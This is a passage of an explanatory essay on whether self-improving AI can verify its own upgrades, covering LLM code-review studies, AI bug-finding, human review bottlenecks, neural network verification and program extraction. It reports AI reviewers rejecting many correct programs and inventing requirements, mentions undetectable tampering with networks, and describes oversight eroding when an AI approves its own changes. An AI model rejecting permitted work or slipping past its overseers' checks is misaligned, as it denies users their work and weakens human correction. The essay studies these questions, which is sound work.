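Every change in Yang's benchmark contains a bug, so a reviewer that objected to everything might look impressive. In March, Jin and Chen (2026) tested for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct code, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They gave five models more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program. The models had to judge from the task description, without running the code, whether each program did its job.

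On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26.2% of the correct programs and accepted 2.4% of the faulty ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 36.0% of the correct programs and accepted 0.6% of the faulty ones. If a gate with these error rates judged 1,000 upgrades, half of them good, it would reject 131 good upgrades and accept 12 bad ones with the shorter prompt. With the longer prompt, it would reject 180 good upgrades and accept 3 bad ones, so it would be closer to sound but less complete.

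Other models went further in this direction. On another set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs with the short prompt and 87.9% with the long one. But models that rejected many correct programs didn't always catch the faulty ones. On a set of classic algorithms, the open model Mistral Small 3.1 rejected 40% of the correct programs and accepted 40% of the faulty ones.

In nearly half of the wrong rejections, the model reported a logic error, often without an example that would prove it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. A gate could therefore require the reviewer to supply an input that makes the program fail, then run the program on that input. Jin and Chen propose a related filter, which runs tests on both the original program and the model's proposed fix. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may reject correct code less often, but the trade-off between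 the two kinds of error will remain wherever the reviewer relies on judgment alone.

### Bugs in software people already use

AI has also found large numbers of previously unknown bugs. In 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies that run important software access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had caught. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than human testers raise.

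Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to CyberScoop, the model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that more than 90% were real. Precision was therefore high, at least for the findings the model rated most serious, but nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many vulnerabilities the model missed.

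People then became the bottleneck because they had to confirm each finding, report it and write a fix. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes Microsoft struggling to fix its bugs as fast as the model found them.

Testing tools can detect many security bugs without knowing what the program is for, because these bugs make it crash or read memory it shouldn't. Logic bugs are harder to detect because they break rules about how the software should behave, and often nobody has written those rules down. For example, a sorting routine that drops repeated numbers still runs without errors and returns a sorted list, so only a tester who knows the repeats should be there will notice the bug.

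Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find such bugs, first on known examples and then in current software. The simplest worked best. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, describes the two most successful. In one, an agent reads the code and looks for flaws. In the other, it tries to argue informally that the code is correct, and each step that fails points to a possible bug. (Claude's attempts at full formal proofs, in Anthropic's project on open-source libraries, exposed bugs in much the same way.)

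The bugs were in software that other software depends on. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists findings in macOS, the Rust compiler, Linux's eBPF verifier and Caliptra, an open design for the security hardware inside chips. The Rust compiler is supposed to reject any ordinary program that could use memory after releasing it. Claude found a five-line program that does this, and the compiler had accepted it for more than seven years. Claude also found more than 100 flaws in the eBPF verifier.

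The compiler and the verifier are both gates, so these results give some support to the hopeful view. A capable model can find flaws in a gate that experts have overlooked for years, and someone can then fix them before an unsafe program gets through.

### Does that success carry over to new AI-written code?

Firefox contains decades of code, in which bugs had accumulated. The 271 vulnerabilities are ones that earlier reviewers and tools had missed, so the count doesn't show what share of the bugs in new code the model would catch. As models work through the backlog, the remaining bugs will increasingly be ones that models tend to miss.

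People wrote and reviewed most old code, and their blind spots differ from a model's, whereas models tend to share blind spots with each other. New code also has less history. A reviewer of Firefox can learn what the software should do from documentation, tests and years of user complaints, but a reviewer of a new feature may have only the prompt that produced it.

One advantage of new code is that a reviewer can check it in small pieces as it arrives, and short changes were easier to review in Yang's regression. Agents lose this advantage if they produce long changes that mix several kinds of work.

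No study here directly compares bug detection in human-written and AI-written code. The bugs in Yang's study come from changes made between 2015 and 2026, so many predate coding agents, and the regression doesn't include who wrote the change. Some evidence suggests AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code. The extra rounds could mean the code was worse or reviewers trusted it less.

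### What happened to human reviewers

The largest field study is by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using the differences in adoption dates between firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version of their paper.

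| Measure | Change after adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% |
| Work spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Work spent on review | +43.4% |

Lines of code rose slightly more than the number of pull requests, so the average pull request became only about 6% longer. That is far too little to explain why review took more than 50% longer. Firms also moved staff into review, and review work grew about as fast as the code did. The queue still got longer, which suggests that each line needs more attention than before.

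The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had expected overworked reviewers to start approving everything, and concedes that at the typical firm they did not. But he cautions that firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages or other serious incidents.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less reassuring evidence from open-source projects for AI research and development. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%, while the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by about half. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but that share fell below 30% for contributors who submitted very large volumes of code. Open-source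 projects depend largely on people who choose to review code, so they are less able than firms to require more review.

At Salesforce, engineers noticed that review time for the largest pull requests had stopped rising and sometimes fell, even as the changes grew past 1,000 lines. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati take this as a sign that reviewers were no longer properly engaging with the changes. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As AI use grew, the median time in review rose more than fivefold, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review.

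Delays like these limit what coding agents achieve. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but finished releases by only 30%. Chen and Stratton's model projects that output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to automate review, whether or not the automated reviewer is good enough. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company that set out in mid-2025 to double accepted pull requests per engineer. Newman and colleagues describe a similar case in which the review load rose just as much and AI largely replaced human reviewers.

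### Capacity is not the same as ability

AI review tools have not yet relieved human reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted such tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

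The tools may still be useful. Teams with the longest queues may be the most likely to adopt them, which would hide a benefit. Reviewers may also have shifted their effort to the questions left for people when an AI catches small mistakes. In the survey, 71% of developers said their reviews now focused more on questions such as design and purpose, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem.

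A self-improving AI that approved its own changes would not have to wait for human reviewers, so these delays are weak evidence about whether it could keep up. The cost of its reviews would be a small obstacle. Opus 5's reviews in Yang's tests took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per change. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. At $2.97 per review, reviewing each one once would cost about $50 million a month, which a large technology company could afford.

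Between February and July, the share of bugs that the best agent missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1%, a factor of about 1.9. At that rate of improvement, the number of missed bugs would stay constant if the number of bugs arriving for review doubled every five and a half months.

For comparison, *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta showing that, over a year, changes per developer rose by 51% and the length of each change by 106%. The amount of code per developer therefore roughly tripled, doubling about every seven months. If the number of bugs per line stayed the same, AI review would have improved slightly faster than the code grew. But this comparison combines a benchmark of mostly small open-source changes with figures from one company, and longer changes are harder to review. The improvement also gets harder to sustain, because cutting the miss rate from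 28.1% by the same factor again would require a detection rate of about 85%, and the next cut would require about 92%.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies follows one system as AI writes more of it. Yang's benchmark compares different projects, and its newest reviewers review old code. The field studies follow firms over time, but they measure queues, comments and reported bugs, none of which gives the share of bugs that reviewers catch.

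A direct test would measure bug detection each time a program written and maintained by AI doubled in size. The model that writes the code and the model that reviews it should improve together, as they would in a self-improving system. Researchers would also need to record the length of each change and how many bugs depend on distant parts of the program, since Yang's results suggest that these matter more than total size.

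Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build a benchmark like theirs from their own code. That works as long as people keep finding and confirming the bugs reviewers miss. In a lights-off factory, nobody would do this independently. The record would contain only the bugs the AI had noticed, and the AI's detection rate could appear to rise while the number of hidden bugs grew.

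## How far can a neural network be verified?

Proofs about programs take advantage of how people write them. The proof for insertion sort is short because one part of the code has a stated purpose, to put a number in its right place, and the rest of the argument can rely on that. Training gives a neural network no such parts, because it adjusts all the weights together to improve the answers and doesn't assign specific jobs to individual neurons. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) describes many neurons in language models as densely entangled, each responding to unrelated kinds of input. A verifier therefore has no obvious lemmas to prove about the parts and usually has to work through the whole network's arithmetic.

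A neural network's arithmetic is simple. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, two neurons and an output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- y = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

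An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Testing can't settle this because there are infinitely many possible inputs. Interval bound propagation carries the whole range through the network at once:

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
3. The output y therefore lies between 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

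This result is correct but too weak, because interval bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same input. Since x can't be positive and negative at once, at least one of the neurons is always 0, and y never exceeds 1. A gate that used interval bounds would be sound but incomplete.

The slack grows with depth. If y is the input to a second copy of the network, that copy's output is the input to a third, and so on, the true range of each output stays between −1 and 1. But if the upper bound on one copy's output is u, the upper bounds on h₁ and h₂ in the next copy are u and 1, so the bound on its output is 2u + 2 − 1 = 2u + 1. The upper bound is 3 after one copy, 7 after two, 15 after three and 2,047 after ten.

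A sharper method, CROWN, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps track of the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. So

y ≤ (x + 1) + (1 − x) − 1 = 1.

The x cancels, so the bound is exact. In larger networks, the bounds from the lines are usually somewhat loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) compared the two methods on networks that recognize handwritten digits. Replacing some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with plain intervals changed the final bounds by less than a ten-millionth in a network with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four layers, and by up to 792 with six.

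When the lines are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and bound each one separately. With enough splitting, it can settle any question about a finite ReLU network. But each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, another example of state explosion.

### Hardness results

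No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The three-switch puzzle shows roughly why. The rule "switch 1 or switch 2 must be on" becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b), which outputs 1 if both switches are off and 0 if either is on. With one such neuron for each rule, the sum of their outputs is 0 exactly when a setting obeys every rule. A few more neurons can penalise in-between values such as a = 0.5. A verifier that could always quickly tell whether the network's output can reach 0 could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

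Language models use a more complicated design, the transformer, which also accepts inputs of varying length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether any input makes a transformer give a particular answer. They studied encoders, a type of transformer that reads a text and classifies it. The problem is undecidable for a class of encoders that

- accept texts of any length;
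- number the positions in the text without limit;
- give all their attention to the highest-scoring positions;
- calculate those scores with a small neural network.

It remains undecidable even if the precision of the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

This result doesn't apply to real models, because they use a fixed number of bits for each number and usually limit the length of the input too. Either restriction makes the problem decidable, but it is still hard. With a limit of n tokens, it is NP-complete if n itself counts towards the problem's size. If only the digits of n count (seven for a limit of a million), it is complete for NEXPTIME, a class in which even checking a certificate can take exponential time. With fixed precision and no limit on length, the problem is at least that hard.

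Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, proved that determining whether two fixed-precision transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete. The problem can therefore require exponential memory, and it would remain intractable even if P equalled NP. It is this hard because a small transformer can encode very complicated behaviour. A finite automaton, a simple machine that engineers know how to analyse, may need to be doubly exponentially larger to do the same thing. The result affects upgrades meant only to make a model faster, since the old version could otherwise serve as the specification against which the new one is checked.

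These are worst-case results, and a trained model may be easier to check than the transformers in the proofs, but the verifier has to use the model's internal structure. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

Reading a network's weights doesn't always reveal tampering. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that someone can alter certain networks in ways no feasible test can detect.

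### What verifiers can do in practice

Every year, research groups test their verifiers on the same networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the July results. The main track had 3,373 questions about networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. For each question, the verifier had to prove that a network had a certain property or find an input that violated it, usually within a few minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, settled 3,164 questions (94%).

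| Network's task | Weights | Property | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | Same label for every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 | 100% |
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Advice stays within set limits for a range of flight conditions | 186 | 100% |
| Classify images (transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 200 | 61.5% |
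| Classify images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 200 | 80% |
| Classify images (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to one, some or all pixels don't change the label | 18 | 100% |

Verification tools have become much faster on the aircraft networks. When researchers first verified these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now complete all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needs about two seconds for many of them.

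Almost a third of the questions behind the overall figure of 94% concern the small sentence classifiers, and without those questions the winner's share is 91%. For these classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes the list as input.

The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every question about it. The comparison favours VGG-16, because some of its questions change only one pixel, while the transformer questions leave out any that a quick method could prove. Still, a transformer with 70,000 weights can be harder to verify than a much larger network of another type.

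One tool, ACT, reported that the property held in all 200 transformer cases. This result needs some caution because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the cases, had filtered out those where it could find a counterexample. A tool that approved everything would therefore have scored about as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other networks. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, so a gate could not safely rely on such tools alone. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds, so that a small program could check it.

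The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, is direct evidence for the hopeful view of self-verification. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, and it settled 3,108 questions with no wrong answers. An AI can therefore already write a verifier that rivals the best ones. However, Vibecheck relies largely on the same kinds of bounds and splitting as they do, so it has the same worst case.

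Frontier language models are far larger than the networks in the competition. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their newest models, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion weights in 2020, about 1,270 times as many as VGG-16. Most of the competition's image questions are also about small changes to one particular image, so a proof doesn't show how the network would answer for other images.

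### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove something about a network's performance on all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. Researchers who know the algorithm may be able to prove facts about the network without trying every input.

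Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all used much the same method. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copied the number that received the most attention.

A computer can try all 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million. A shorter proof relies on the model's output being a blend of contributions from the numbers it attends to. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed list they came from. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations based on the explanation and assume the worst about what the approximations leave out.

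| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations, with careful bounds on the errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one technique for combining the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part and bound its errors crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The first shortcut reduces the work about four-million-fold and lowers guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduces the work only another 16-fold and lowers guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so these drops reflect only how much accuracy the researchers can prove.

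The difficulty comes from small numbers in the weights that the explanation doesn't account for, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In practice, these errors largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume that they will. For example, 10,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They could have avoided this by multiplying out the full matrices, but then the proof would no longer have saved that computation, which is the purpose of a short proof.

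They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, better interpretability would not be enough, because a researcher who understood the algorithm perfectly would still have to account for the noise. Researchers could instead estimate how errors typically combine, but the result would no longer be a proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for a different purpose, grading explanations of networks. A better explanation allows a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee. A self-improving system could use the method to check its explanation of how it works, but so far the method works only on models far simpler than such a system.

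### Reaching larger models one layer at a time

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends some guarantees to GPT-2, a small language model. It proves bounds on how the first two layers of the 124-million-weight version distribute attention near a particular input, taking about a second per sample in the first layer. These bounds don't establish that the model's final answer is right.

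Ladner and Althoff examined the simpler networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model because their features are easier to interpret. They gave an example of how these stand-ins can mislead. The features for a sentence about growing a pathogen correctly indicated a biological culture, but after a slight rewording they indicated workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have approved a dangerous request.

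The researchers then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far each stand-in could differ from the part of GPT-2 it represents when words are replaced with synonyms. The match was worse in later layers. Attacks also found large differences there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Training one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive synonym replacement. GPT-2 itself may be partly responsible, since it predicted a different next word after 21% of single-word replacements.

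Each of these proofs covers only one layer. The verifier can't yet track a range of inputs through all of GPT-2, so the researchers estimated a separate range for each layer from examples. The proofs therefore don't combine into a guarantee about the whole model.

More hardware helps to some extent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory use on each by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. But in the mode that splits problems into cases, most of the memory went to extra variables for individual neurons, which this method doesn't divide between processors.

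### Size, structure or specification?

The computation needed for a single pass of interval bounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so computing some bound for a larger network is feasible. Computing one tight enough to be useful is harder. As a network gets deeper, the verifier may need many more splits to keep the same precision, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially.

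The competition report includes a small test of how a network's width affects verification. Researchers trained pairs of image classifiers in the same way, one wider than the other, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 queries about each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. "Proven accuracy" is the share of images for which the verifier could prove that the network gives the right label despite small changes to the image.

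| Image set and size of change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proven accuracy | Questions that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

For small changes, the wider network was more accurate but harder to verify, as the pessimistic view predicts. For larger changes, width made almost no difference. A larger network therefore isn't always harder to verify, and training can make a network easier to check. Such training may reduce accuracy, since the networks trained to withstand larger changes were much less accurate on ordinary images. These results don't give a value for the exponent a in the pace condition, and no study here has measured one for language models.

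A neural network's lack of structure seems to be a bigger obstacle to verification than its size. The network has no modules that a verifier could check separately. If researchers could find such modules, or turn the network into an ordinary program, size would matter much less.

However, even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would have no property to prove for upgrades meant to improve reasoning, because those upgrades lack a specification.

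## Would an advanced AI rebuild itself in a form it can verify?

Neural networks are hard to verify partly because training leaves their weights tangled. An AI that can change any part of itself could move some of its abilities into ordinary code, or into a network with a simpler structure, and then prove things about the new version.

### Reasons to expect a rewrite

In *Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of his 2007 Stanford talk, Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would eventually improve their programming languages, their hardware and the logics in which they write specifications, as well as their own programs. Such a system could choose a language that makes proofs easy.

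The same economic reasoning can also favour complicated designs. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Omohundro gave the example of a system that keeps its data compressed in main memory and unpacks it in the processor's cache. This could make the system faster, but it would also give a verifier more to check, and Omohundro thought it too complicated for any human programmer to attempt. Omohundro's general rule was that a rational system shifts resources between its parts until an extra unit of resources would be worth the same in each part. By that rule, a system would make a part easier to verify only while this did more for its goals than spending the effort elsewhere. It would have good reason to rebuild its gate, where one fault can affect every later upgrade, and much less reason to rebuild the part that recommends films.

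In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and then running only verified code. Networks learn well because a small change to a weight usually causes a small change in the output, so training can calculate which way to adjust each weight. Programs are much harder to improve this way, since changing one character often breaks them. But they argue that this advantage of networks matters only during learning. Once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well, so they expect no loss of performance.

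Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to get verifiable code from a model. The model could write down what it knows, as physicists write equations for falling objects, though they concede that doing this for all its knowledge may take human-level general intelligence. Alternatively, another AI could work out the algorithm from the model's weights, which is what most experiments have tried.

### Extracting programs from small networks

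In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) present MIPS, a method that automatically turns small trained networks into Python programs. One of their networks adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time. Its internal state always falls into one of four clusters, which represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. MIPS records how each input moves the network from one cluster to another, then searches for short formulas that fit the record. The resulting program adds each pair of digits plus the carry from the previous pair. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly.

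MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, including 11 that MIPS did not. The table shows how MIPS did on some of the main kinds of task.

| Task | Number of tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the current number or an earlier one | 7 | 7 |
| Add up all the numbers so far, or the last few | 7 | 7 |
| Simple logic on bits, such as AND and OR | 4 | 4 |
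| Add two numbers written in binary | 1 | 1 |
| Add two numbers written in base 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Keep a running total modulo 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Find the smallest, largest or most common number so far | 5 | 0 |

The researchers had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so these failures all occurred during extraction. Adding in base 3 uses the same carrying method as adding in binary, yet MIPS solved only the binary task. A short program is therefore not enough for extraction to succeed, because the network must also store its information in a form that the tool can decode. For example, MIPS assumes a limited number of distinct states, but the networks that found the most common number used continuous quantities.

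Extracted code can also be as hard to understand as the weights. One program for adding the last five numbers started with five variables set to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and calculated its answer by subtracting one of them from 483. When MIPS simplified the network before extracting the code, the program simply stored the last five numbers and added them.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The length of a direct translation grows exponentially with the number of layers. For one four-layer model that found the most common character in a text, the translation was 16,201,616 lines long. The researchers then removed everything that made little difference to the model's answers, which left three lines.

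The method worked best on models that had learned a general rule. When a model could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 tasks about simple formal languages. It failed on all six tasks where the model could not handle longer inputs. This is encouraging because a self-improving system would have reason to learn general rules anyway.

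One program extracted from a model sorts a list by repeatedly writing the smallest number greater than the last one it wrote. From 10, 15, 4, 9 it produces 4, 9, 10, 15. Anyone reading the rule can see that it would write a repeated number only once, a fault that tests on lists without repeats would miss. However, Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs. A proof about such a program might therefore not hold for the model, and a system that ran the program instead could give different answers on up to a tenth of inputs.

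### Replacing parts of language models

Attention heads determine which earlier words a language model draws information from. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs to imitate all 1,664 heads in four models, one program per head, for about $150. Replacing a quarter of a model's heads with the best-fitting programs raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by as little as 16%. The programs also fitted larger models better, with an average overlap of 79% for a model with three billion weights and 69% for GPT-2.

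But the programs determine only which tokens a head attends to, and the network still computes what to do with the information from those tokens. Some of the replaced heads also did very little. In one model, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved that part of a model the size of GPT-2 correctly closes a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. Somani first looked for a small circuit in the trained model that already did this. The best candidate had 17 connections and was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For brackets, which follow the same rule with different symbols, the only circuit that made no mistakes used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

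Somani therefore removed a hard-to-verify operation from the model and replaced a head with a short program. The whole model's perplexity rose only from 24.7 to 25.6. A circuit with three connections then passed a formal check on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. The proof covers only those prompts, and Somani found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

The experiment also showed that an AI could install verified parts in its own network without coming to depend on them. In the unmodified model, removing the two heads that seemed responsible left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, because other parts could do the same job. When Somani retrained the whole model around the new programs, it got every answer right but no longer needed the programs. Somani avoided this by freezing all the weights except the programs' own, though the other parts that could do the job remained.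 A proof about an installed part is therefore of little use unless the system also shows that its behaviour depends on that part.

### Building a readable network from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid tangled circuits by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero while training it on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit for closing quotations had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another recorded its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the quotation.

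Understanding a circuit let the researchers predict a failure. One sparse model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. In a long list, the other text diluted the signal, so the model closed a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model also revealed a fault in models not built to be readable.

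Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest building a sparse counterpart for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

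An AI can also write a network's weights directly instead of training them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks written this way that play the video game Breakout. OpenAI's Astra devised a strategy and expressed it by setting only 4% of the weights, whereas training sets nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a strong Breakout network itself, but it translated Astra's into Python code that matched the network in every game state. So a weaker model can sometimes read what a stronger one has written. But Astra could already state a strategy for Breakout, while developers train large networks mainly for abilities that nobody knows how to write down.

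### Does everything a model knows fit in a program?

Some knowledge may have no simple form. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a simple program, because its training data is so varied, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove a real general AI safe and suspected that any provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computation.

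A long program can still be checkable. A table of the boiling points of a million compounds is long, but a system can check each line separately. An AI could move knowledge that consists of separate facts like these from its weights into a database. An ability such as recognising sarcasm is harder to move because it depends on many weak clues that change each other's meaning. A program with a million interacting rules for sarcasm might be no easier to verify than the network.

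Suppose a program extracted from GPT-3 had one line for every thousand weights, or 175 million lines. At the seL4 team's rates, verifying it would take about 230,000 person-years if it split into independent modules the size of seL4, and nearly five billion if every part could affect every other part. Having AI do some of the work would lower both figures.

### Performance and competition

Learned systems have repeatedly beaten systems that people structured by hand. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, used handwritten rules to judge positions until its developers replaced them with a small neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that trained translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program.

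They could reply that this history concerns programs people designed without a network's help, while an extracted program would start from what the network had learned. That is reasonable, but experiments don't yet support their expectation that performance won't suffer. Programs match networks on small tasks such as binary addition, but language models have become somewhat worse at predicting text when programs replaced some of their parts.

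Any such loss matters more if a system has rivals. Suppose every developer's effective computing power grows tenfold each year. A system that needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a rival for the same ability would then be two to three years behind. It could reduce the gap by rewriting only its gate and a few other critical parts. Tegmark and Omohundro propose removing the rival's advantage with a worldwide standard under which powerful hardware runs only code that comes with a proof of safety. That would require every major chip maker to cooperate, and some way to deal with the chips already in use.

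Competition would favour a rewrite if a cleaner design were also faster. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI comes to understand its own circuits, replaces them with a more efficient design and moves parts of its thinking into code, which makes it smarter and faster. According to Manuel's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scenario is its authors' best guess, informed by trends, war games and expert feedback. It is a story about a possible future, so it is not evidence that a large network can be rewritten this way.

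### What must the rewrite preserve?

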